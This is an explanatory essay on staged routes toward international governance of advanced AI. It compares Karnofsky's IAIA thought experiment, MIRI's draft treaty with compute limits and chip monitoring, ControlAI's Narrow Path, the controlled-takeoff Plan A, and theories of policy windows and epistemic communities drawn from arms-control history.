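# Reaching global governance of advanced AI in stages

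## The ideal authority and the problem of reaching it

Global governance of advanced AI means the rules, agreements and institutions through which states and companies would jointly control the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from shared safety standards to an international body with the power to close a laboratory. Most of the systems they cover don't exist yet. Transformative AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence would be far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. The usual argument for governing such systems globally is that an accident with one could hurt people in countries that had no part in building it. Many people who think about the subject can describe a global authority that would handle the danger well,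 but most of them agree that nobody could create it today. Some hope to reach it in stages, by preparing the ground and building weaker institutions first.

### An agency that everyone trusts

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, included such a body in a thought experiment and called it IAIA, short for International AI Agency. The name echoes that of the IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites. In the thought experiment, an invented company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It then has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Karnofsky asks what Magma and IAIA should do with that time.

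IAIA's first task is to track every major AI project, how close each one is to transformative AI, and what safety tests it runs. When a project looks dangerous, the agency can start with private talks and public criticism. It can also endorse careful companies, which helps them recruit, and the owners of large data centres might give endorsed companies priority access to computing power. Where governments have granted it legal powers, IAIA can order penalties or a shutdown; elsewhere it can only recommend them. It might require every system above a certain level of ability to pass the best available safety tests, and it might use trustworthy AI systems to look for violations. If dangerous systems are about to spread and milder measures have failed, IAIA can call on governments to suppress AI development by force. Karnofsky explicitly includes cyberattacks and the credible threat of military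 intervention.

Karnofsky leaves the agency's legal form open, anywhere from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. For most of the argument, it relies mainly on informal legitimacy. It has attracted the best people, its recommendations are well argued, and governments follow them by default. It needs this legitimacy partly because Karnofsky wants it to use judgement, which others must respect, rather than follow a fixed scheme in which a specified event triggers a specified response. Law can speed up action on its recommendations. For example, the US Congress could authorise the president in advance to act on a formal IAIA recommendation. But it would mostly be governments, not the agency, that order inspectors home or cut off a data centre's power, so the agency's strength depends on their readiness to act on its recommendations.

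All this assumes that IAIA and Magma are both good actors, in intention and conduct, and that each sees the other that way. Karnofsky makes this optimistic assumption deliberately, and it lets him consider more strategies. With less trust, Magma would avoid steps that needed the agency's help, and IAIA might come to treat Magma as an adversary. The assumption is a reasonable way to find out what a good agency would be for, but it doesn't explain how the two came to trust each other. In 2022, Karnofsky did not think anyone should push for a real regulatory body yet, and advised laying groundwork instead.

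The strongest version of IAIA comes close to an *ideal authority*, an imagined global body that is competent, trusted and able to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. It is not a world government, because Karnofsky's scenario leaves the same governments in charge of the same populations and the agency's remit is AI. But trust and the power to stop projects are hard to combine. The nonprofit version might earn trust easily but be unable to stop any project, while a body that could stop any project would need the trust of governments with good reason to fear it.

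### Where the study of ideals comes from

Researchers call this kind of exercise "AI ideal governance." The term appears in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *AI Governance* divides the subject into three clusters and compares them to parts of building a new city. Work on the "technical landscape" is like studying the strength and price of steel. "AI politics" is like studying the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city and may harm one another in pursuing them. "AI ideal governance" is like drawing up the master plan. Its central question is what people would build together if they could cooperate well enough, and Dafoe called it the least developed cluster.

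His reasons for drawing master plans are practical. People steer better when they know where they want to go, and a shared picture of the destination can make cooperation easier, because powerful actors can check that the plan leaves room for their interests. Some principles are also easier to adopt while the stakes are low. Nobody yet knows who will own the wealth that advanced AI creates, so people may be willing to promise now to share it, but much less willing once it is clear who the owners are.

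Dafoe also sketched four kinds of international institution, in order of strength:

- an agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance;
- a body like the World Trade Organization or the IAEA, which also checks compliance, rules on breaches and authorises states to impose sanctions;
- an institution strong enough to enforce cooperation itself;
- an agency that controls the dangerous technology directly and holds a monopoly on it, as American planners in 1946 wanted an Atomic Development Authority to do for nuclear materials.

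Dafoe thought the standards agency feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He observes that international cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few states and ends in institutions. But he ordered his list by strength, so it doesn't show that the options would follow one another in time, or that a standards agency tends to become an enforcer. Given a sufficiently appealing and robust model of governance, he writes, the problem "reduces to one of sequencing", of how to move from the present to that future. That sequence may be harder to find than the model.

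Rory Gillis took up the neglected cluster in 2022. Gillis described *ideal governance* as research on what institutions for AI should look like, rather than what they look like now. Gillis defended this research against the charge that it is dangerous or useless, and published twenty open questions, including which strategies it would take to reach a given ideal.

### What is missing

An ideal authority would need the consent of the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies and has refused. On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, repeated the position at the Security Council that week. He saw no grounds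 for a pause or for new structures of global governance. He also said that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Kratsios was objecting to gradual movement towards global governance as well as to global governance itself, so the US government will view each small step of a staged plan with suspicion.

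Political will exists in some places. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The American position is also softer in private than in public. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described talks between the two governments in the same week as Trump's speech, and they later agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Yet even people who favour such talks support only limited goals for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, called a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted a modest exchange of technical practices and advised against anything like an arms-control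 deal.

The people in charge also disagree about the danger. Trump has dismissed the warnings of AI safety advocates and compared them to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). The industry is split too. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Chinese and American specialists may be closer to each other than the American factions are. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Similar test results do not commit either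 government to anything, but they suggest that at least the people who run the tests could reach a shared view of the evidence.

*Verification*, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, is a more technical gap. Dafoe listed conditions that make international cooperation on transformative AI more likely, including that outsiders can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on this condition and on three others: whether the parties agree on what compliance consists of, how much a party loses if its rival cheats, and how tempting cheating is. He hoped that research could improve matters. Eight years later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still warning that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to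 set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In November he told the Security Council that countries had yet to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks.

Finally, there is no body that states would obey. The UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country gets a voice, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives them all the same evidence; Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes both. Neither can order a company to stop training a model. On 23 November Guterres asked member states to build a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. His request suggests that no such framework existed.

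The gaps reinforce one another. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to admit inspectors. Without inspectors, rivals face a *commitment problem*: a promise to slow down is hard to believe when the state that made it will later gain by breaking it. Few states will give real power to a new body while they expect others to cheat. So which gap reformers try to close first matters a lot.

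### Getting there and staying there

Suppose the residents of a busy street want it closed to cars, with bollards at both ends and a garage round the corner. This is their *end state*, the institution or agreement that a route aims at. They do not have the votes for it, so they begin with one car-free Sunday a month, which lets the shopkeepers find out whether customers still come. If customers still come, the shopkeepers drop their opposition to the garage, and once it is built, the residents can win the vote on bollards. This is a *staged route*, a planned sequence of steps toward an end state, each meant to make the next one possible.

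*Accessibility* is whether people can get to an arrangement from where they are now, and *stability* is whether it would last once they got there. An arrangement often has one without the other. The neighbours could agree tomorrow to park elsewhere, but the deal would collapse as soon as somebody noticed the empty space outside their front door. The bollards and the garage might last for decades, because hardly anyone would vote to bring the traffic back, but today there is no majority for them. The risk with the monthly Sunday is that it may suit everybody so well that the neighbours never go any further.

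A voluntary pause in AI development seems easy to agree to and easy to abandon. The ideal authority is supposed to be hard to establish but durable, though nobody has shown that it would be. Dafoe wants institutions that resist drift and hijacking, and he names two ways they could fail, totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority. An authority that had failed in either way and that nobody could remove would still be stable. This would be a case of *lock-in*, a state of affairs, good or bad, that has become very hard to change. Dafoe sees a tension between security and autonomy. He thinks safety may require a concentration of power, but several cooperating powers might also achieve it, in which case a single authority would be the wrong goal.

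### Four ways to proceed

People who accept that the authority is out of reach today still disagree about what to do. Some would decide on the end state first and choose each step for how it helps to reach it. Others expect large changes to pass only in a *policy window*, a short period that often follows a crisis, and would prepare designs, knowledge and trained people before it opens. A third group hopes that a few countries could start a joint AGI project, which would grow into the authority as its technology advanced and more countries joined. A fourth thinks reformers should not choose an end state, and should repair institutions piece by piece while they learn what works.

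These views part on a handful of questions:

- Can an ideal that people may never reach still tell them what to do next?
- Which steps have to come first, and is it better to take them gradually or all at once?
- Do small agreements grow into strong authority, or do they take its place?
- Is there time to finish a staged route before transformative AI arrives?
- Would a body able to stop any AI project be safe to create?

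## The case for fixing the end state and building up to it

Some reformers want to write the final agreement first and then work out which steps lead to it. Their best argument is that the agreement's parts depend on one another. A government that adopts them one at a time, without a plan for the whole, may stop at a combination that doesn't work.

A treaty could, for example, cap the computing power used to train AI models. Companies make these models through training runs, in which specialised chips perform enormous numbers of arithmetic operations, and the cap would limit the size of a run. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that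 rate, in a little over four years, a run one hundredth the size of today's could produce an equally capable model. The cap would no longer prevent much, and governments would have to restrict research as well, which is much harder to agree on. Reformers who designed the whole agreement first would know this from the start.

Working backwards also shows governments what to avoid now. A secret data centre breaks no rule today, but a state that builds one will find it harder to convince a rival later that it has declared all its chips. Scher and colleagues therefore ask governments not to build secret data centres, years before any agreement would forbid them.

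A detailed goal also gives people something to measure smaller proposals against. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had this in mind when he and his colleagues published their own plan. If a politician wants to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether the plan leads somewhere better.

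### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such an end state as a legal text with fifteen articles. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. The agreement would forbid superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The drafters concede that the political will for it doesn't exist and offer it as an end goal for AI governance. The version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the same council and limits.

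The United States and China would run the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which sets policy and can act only when its members agree. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and updates the definitions. Its director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

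The limits on training use FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in a run:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement bans training outright.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data, and may use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must each give written permission.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- For models that already exist, further training may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

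The ban would be severe. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and no company could train a new model with even a tenth of that compute. People could keep using the models they already have.

The parties would check compliance by monitoring chips. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Sixteen H100s running continuously would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a banned run on an unmonitored cluster would be very slow. But they would need only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so the rule on reporting smaller runs depends partly on honest reporting. If research continued freely for four years, a 10²² FLOP run might also produce a model as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP run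 produces today.

The agreement would therefore control or prohibit research that makes general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work that would defeat the monitoring, such as methods for training one model across scattered computers. It would not restrict narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, which would make it easier to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. But a researcher can carry an idea across a border far more easily than a rack of chips, and a member of the team said after publication that they did not yet have good answers on the details of the agreement's article on research.

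A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues admit that exit rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

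### Why the drafters gave up a central authority

Earlier designs gave an international body more to do. In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed a body that would monitor AI development and enforce the ban on large training runs. The team had also worked from an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When they released the November agreement, they explained that they had moved away from a highly centralised authority. The new body would help states coordinate, while the United States and China would do most of the checking with their existing intelligence services.

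In their notes on the agreement, Scher and colleagues say they wanted to give each side the assurance it needs while taking away as little of its autonomy as possible and without hampering existing intelligence work. The technical body keeps only the functions that have to be in one place, such as maintaining a single set of limits.

The result is much weaker than an ideal authority. The technical body could never close a project that Washington or Beijing wanted to protect, because either could veto its decisions. If one of the two cheated, the other would have to rely on its own spies and threats. Every other country would live under limits that those two governments set and only they could relax. These weaknesses may be necessary to create a body that the two governments might accept.

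Within about three months, the people who knew this end state best had redesigned its central institution. A reformer who follows their plan should therefore treat the end state as the best current design, and prefer early steps that would still be useful if the design changed again. Counting chips is one such step, but hiring a large international inspectorate in 2025 would not have been.

### From a declaration to an agreement

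The draft's Appendix C describes six stages. Scher and colleagues present them as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and base them on how earlier arms control talks built confidence.

Stage One requires little of either government. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Both governments begin to track chips and research, publish limited figures, and pay for early work on verification. Of these steps, tracking matters most for the later stages, because a government can't declare chips it hasn't counted.

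In Stage Two, senior officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. They do not share the models, but they warn each other before major training runs. Each side can then compare the other's reports with what its own intelligence services have found. A few years of honest reports would give both governments some reason to believe the declarations that later limits would depend on. Other countries begin to make voluntary disclosures in the same format.

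In Stage Three, the two governments negotiate the training ban, the consolidation of chips and the restrictions on research. They also test ways of checking what chips are doing, so that they can find faults before either side's security depends on those methods.

The agreement takes effect in Stage Four. Under MIRI's plan, the coalition would attract other countries by offering access to its computing clusters, and would deny chips to those that stayed out. MIRI thinks this could work because the chip supply chain is narrow. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

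The drafters do not intend the ban to be permanent, so two more stages follow. In Stage Five, the world uses the time gained to work on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. In Stage Six, it puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence.

The move into Stage Four is the most difficult step in this sequence, but the appendix gives it only one sentence. Until then, the parties mostly share information, whereas from Stage Four on they give up free use of their own chips, and each lets the other's inspectors block its companies' training runs. A government might willingly share information for years and still refuse to accept those limits.

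The appendix also names no event that would move the parties from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more demanding steps as political will increases. MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or a better grasp of the danger among policymakers might increase it. All of these come from outside the plan, but the drafters could have added tests of progress within it. For example, the parties might start negotiating limits once each side's intelligence had matched the other's reports for two years, and bring the agreement into force once inspectors had caught a set of violations staged to test them. Without such tests, a government can stay at Stage Two indefinitely and still claim to be on the way to Stage Four.

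Appendix B lists things that governments could do at once:

- map where the world's AI chips are, and study how smugglers move them;
- develop tamper-resistant devices that report a chip's location and the kind of work it is doing;
- set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials;
- train people to monitor AI projects, and run trial inspections with satellite data;
- arrange for AI companies to brief the government privately on major advances.

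Most of these steps would be useful even if no agreement followed, and some have support from people who do not want MIRI's end state. According to Larsen, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The White House also agreed to the incident channel with China while rejecting global control of AI. Governments can take early steps without accepting the end state, so an early step is weak evidence that a government intends to take the later ones.

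### Starting at home, or with the middle powers

MIRI's route begins with the two strongest AI powers, while *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, begins with national law. In its first phase, countries prohibit superintelligence for about twenty years. They also ban the developments that seem most likely to lead to it, such as AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems. In the second phase, they build international institutions to keep the prohibition from collapsing under rivalry between states. They turn to developing advanced AI under human control only after that. ControlAI followed the paper with a Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign to put the case to lawmakers.

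Starting with national law lets a parliament act without waiting for a rival, but the countries that act first also carry most of the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A law that took effect only once China had passed a similar one would avoid this problem, but it would require the negotiation that starting with national law was supposed to postpone. In the United States, where the White House has rejected a pause, the plan has not got past its first phase.

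A 2026 proposal would start with middle powers such as France, the UK and the EU, or any other willing governments, founding an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. Its early decision-making would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the six-country body from which the EU grew. In its final form, the organisation would hold most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Member states would keep their own means of halting dangerous projects, to prevent the organisation from becoming a tyranny.

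In this sequence, the institution exists before the great powers agree to it. Its founders could work out how to run shared facilities and write the rules under which others could join. But an organisation for controlling computing power would begin with little of it, so the founders would also announce in advance, somewhat vaguely, which kinds of AI development would lead them to intervene. They would hope to change opinion in the countries that resist and make cooperation look like the safer choice. The announcement might also look like a threat, and states with nuclear weapons could respond badly. Control of the chip supply is less dangerous leverage, but it gives the Netherlands, home of ASML, more influence than France or the UK.

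### A halt or a controlled takeoff

Reformers disagree about what the United States and China should do if they gained joint control of the chips. MIRI wants them to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI. Others want a *controlled takeoff*, in which governments let AI advance slowly under supervision and use the improved systems to solve safety problems.

The most detailed version of a controlled takeoff is Plan A, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year scenario in which a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The scenario assumes that American leaders make good choices while China and everyone else follow their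 own interests, so it explores what a wise American government could achieve but leaves open how to get one.

Plan A also has stages. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how the two governments quickly make a crude stopgap deal and develop it into a mature regime. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, monitoring and tight limits on outgoing data keep those systems contained while they work on alignment.

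Plan A raises two main objections to a long halt, and the first is that the deal would collapse. Alexander points to New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the even shorter life of the Iran nuclear deal. One Plan A author estimates a roughly 35 to 40 per cent chance, with wide error bars, that a slowdown deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. Supporters of Plan A also report that such regimes often broke down in wargames they ran, in which people play the governments involved.

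The wargames are suggestive but hard to weigh, because the report omits how many games people played and why the deals failed. They also count against Plan A, which relies on a deal between the same two governments. So they can't settle the choice between the plans without an argument about what state the world would be in when the deal failed. Plan A's supporters argue that three years of supervised progress would have produced useful safety research, while a halt of the same length would mostly have bought time.

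Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that answer. Plan A would hold back software improvements from about 2030 but let computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and again by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the two countries would resume their race with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as they had at the start. Plan A's remedy is to make progress reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, includes a proposal that each country could destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal. But this would have to work when the two governments trusted each other least. MIRI's halt carries a milder form of the same risk because it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues note that if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a country that broke the agreement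 might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the less drastic halt because it preserves the safe uses of AI.

The other objection is that a halt would give secret projects time to catch up. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. If that is right, the world could safely pause for several years, but probably not for fifty. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the halt.

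MIRI's case against Plan A is that AI progress may go wrong even under supervision. Early AGI systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and more capable ones would be more helpful to safety researchers but also more dangerous. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection. A halt is also simpler to administer. Under Plan A, officials must repeatedly decide whether the next increase in capability is safe, and they could get any of these decisions wrong. One of the plan's authors, replying to criticism in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, called its governance "relatively structureless" and said that nations would have to muddle through case by case, though he still thought this would be much better than the present situation. MIRI's draft at least specifies who can block a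 decision.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. MIRI wants superintelligence eventually, and one of Plan A's authors told a critic that the AI Futures Project had included a halt in *AI 2040* as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Some advocates of a halt say that nobody expects governments to jump straight to either plan. In their view, reformers would begin with whatever cooperation they could get, and a halt would need only two or three more steps once most of Plan A was in place.

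That is true of the first steps. Both plans need an inventory of chips, trustworthy monitoring and a working relationship between Washington and Beijing, and governments could start on all of these before choosing between the plans. But the plans diverge earlier than the reply suggests. Plan A would have the leading data centres publish their architectures and training methods so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices, while MIRI's plan would make it illegal to publish research that brings superintelligence closer. A government can end a halt and adopt Plan A later, but it can't take back research already published under Plan A. Governments therefore have to choose the end state before the first major disclosure of research, which could come years before either plan is complete.

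## The case for preparing designs, knowledge and people for a crisis

MIRI's agreement and Plan A both need far more political will than any government has shown, and MIRI hopes that a crisis or near miss might create it. Other reformers base their whole strategy on that hope. Because no one knows when a crisis will come, they prepare the designs, knowledge and people a government would need in advance.

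In a footnote to the thought experiment about IAIA, Karnofsky says he expects a policy change to be much easier if people have already analysed the arguments and worked out the details, and if experts who can give good advice already have jobs in governments and think tanks. *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics* (Karnofsky, 2013) gives an example, quoting an essay on the American health care reform of 2010. The essay credits think tanks and advocacy groups with settling the outlines well in advance and giving presidential candidates a workable plan. Foundations had also paid for years of round tables with groups that could have blocked the reform, such as small businesses.

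The example is appealing, but the evidence for it is limited. GiveWell's *How to approach policy-oriented philanthropy*, published when Karnofsky worked at that charity evaluator, says its staff had not vetted the case studies behind the long-term approach. Open Philanthropy's *Track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* adds that many of the claimed successes had diffuse effects and sometimes took ten years or more. Over such a long period, it is hard to tell whether a foundation caused a reform or just happened to support it.

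The idea is much older. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that "only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change", and that what people do then depends on the ideas "lying around". Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage. Friedman thought that people like himself should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them alive until "the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". The word "only" is too strong, as some later examples will show, but "perceived" is important because an event that officials regard as a technical fault will not open a policy window, however alarmed the experts are.

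### Why the solution has to come first

If a ferry sinks and the transport minister wants new safety rules within a month, the minister will probably choose among rules that somebody has already written. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon turned observations like this into a model of how issues reach a government's agenda.

Kingdon's model has three streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as largely independent. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds ideas and worked-out solutions, and the political stream holds conditions such as the national mood. When a policy window opens, a *policy entrepreneur*, someone who has put time, energy and money into a proposal, can present it as the answer to the problem everyone is suddenly discussing.

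The streams also move at different speeds, since attention can shift overnight but solutions develop slowly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that ideas in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup" go through a "softening", in which advocates revise them until a large community of specialists finds them technically and politically feasible. Policy & Politics' *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018) concludes that by the time people notice a problem, it is too late to produce a solution, so entrepreneurs should write the solution first and then look for problems to attach it to. This approach can advance bad solutions as well as good ones.

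DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied Kingdon's model between 2014 and 2022. They also report the complaint that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on definitions, which makes the model hard to test. If researchers recognise a window only because a law passed, they can use the model to explain any success afterwards but not to predict one. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, accept that nobody can know in advance whether a particular event will shift the political agenda.

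The larger difficulty for global governance is that Kingdon studied the federal government of one country. An agreement between the United States and China needs policy windows to open in both countries at roughly the same time, and the same event can push the two governments in opposite directions. An American AI accident that frightened Congress might look to Chinese leaders like a chance to catch up. International preparation therefore also has to give the two governments similar reasons to be alarmed by the same events.

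### Designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions that governments might build. Its eleven contributors, including Dafoe, came from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They started with functions that somebody would have to perform, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance, and grouped those that seemed to belong together.

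| Institution | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish an expert consensus on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization | Keeping up with AI progress; persuading states to join |
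| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer societies access to advanced AI | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | The same systems can do harm; many societies lack the infrastructure to use them |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and advanced models | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from companies |

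The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI with much the same job as the proposed commission, which was the proposed institution that would require the least of states. No existing body has the compliance powers proposed for the governance organisation.

The 2023 proposals were not specific enough for a minister to sign, though. Ho and colleagues deliberately left open whether the institutions should be new or grow out of existing ones, and whether the conditions in which they would work best were likely to arise. That was reasonable for 2023. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* found the same imbalance across the field, with more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. The reviewer also estimated that the review captured at most about 70 per cent of the research on many questions, partly because so much of it was unpublished. An unpublished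 design is not "lying around" in Friedman's sense, and outsiders can't find its mistakes.

MIRI's fifteen articles are much closer to what an official could use in an emergency. They specify the limits, who may change them and how quickly, who inspects, and how a member leaves. A usable draft needs all of these, because negotiators under pressure will otherwise settle them badly or put them off. It also needs a smaller version that a single government could adopt in a week, such as a compulsory register of large chip clusters, in case the opportunity to act is brief.

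Drafts also go out of date because training keeps getting more efficient. At the rate MIRI's drafters cite, a compute limit written in 2025 and first used in 2028 would allow training runs equivalent to 27 times the compute they intended. Ho and colleagues cite a similar rate, roughly tenfold every two years. Someone therefore has to keep revising the limits while no government is interested, and foundations may find that harder to fund than the first draft.

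The health care planners spent years talking to the people who could have stopped them. The American and Chinese governments could read the text MIRI published, but that is not the same as having negotiated over it. The most important objections will come from officials in both governments and from the companies whose training runs would end. A drafter who learned of these objections only during the crisis would have little time to answer them.

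### Knowledge, and the experts behind the ABM Treaty

Of all the preparations for a crisis, a reliable way of inspecting a rival's data centres is the hardest to improvise. Somebody has to design the method, try to defeat it, and redesign it, and the rival has to believe the results. This takes longer than drafting a treaty, which a government can do in a few weeks if it has to.

In 2022 Karnofsky raised the speculative possibility of chips that would let other parties monitor their use or even shut them down. A year later, Ho and colleagues thought that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult. The plans have since become much more detailed, but MIRI's draft still lists tamper-resistant devices and trial inspections as work for governments to begin, and countries have yet to agree on the common methods that Guterres asked for. Engineers now know what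 to build and test, but they don't yet have a system that the US and Chinese governments would trust.

Governments also need some shared understanding of what they fear. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) gives the most relevant history. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. The American experts who favoured these limits reasoned that a state with good defences might feel safe enough to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through them.

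Adler calls these experts an *epistemic community*, a network of people with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. They included economists who applied game theory to nuclear strategy and scientists who advised President Eisenhower. The American government based its negotiations on their ideas, which also spread to the Soviet Union. This took a long time, as Thomas Schelling, one of the economists, published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, twelve years before the treaty.

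Adler traced the ideas as a historian would, through the experts' books, participants' memoirs and correspondence with Schelling. This method can show that the theory came before the policy and that officials used it. But because Adler studied a single case, and chose one that succeeded, his work can't show how often communities like this one prepare for a treaty that never happens. The community wasn't especially united. Adler describes several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, which should encourage AI researchers who can't agree on everything.

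*The purposes of arms control*, a 2018 essay, distinguishes three reasons for limiting weapons: to disarm, to make war less likely by stabilising the balance, and to gain an advantage over the other side. The ABM Treaty's supporters served all three at once. If so, the experts' theory of stability was only part of the reason the treaty was approved, and some of the votes came from people who wanted something else. An AI agreement may also need to be ambiguous enough for people with different aims to support it. For example, a senator who wants to keep China behind and a scientist who fears extinction could both support a register of chips.

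The treaty also suggests that reform need not wait for a disaster. Adler stresses that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so theories and models shaped what they expected one to be like. The experts helped make the treaty possible by changing officials' beliefs over more than a decade. This may be a more useful precedent for AI than reform after a disaster, because a catastrophe large enough to persuade everyone might leave nobody able to act.

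### People

Reformers also want people in place who can use the drafts and understand the evidence. Fellowships can put technical specialists in ministries and legislators' offices. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the government its own staff to test models, and informal networks let specialists in different countries share what they learn. The effects of these efforts are hard to measure, because there is little record when an adviser talks a minister out of a bad clause.

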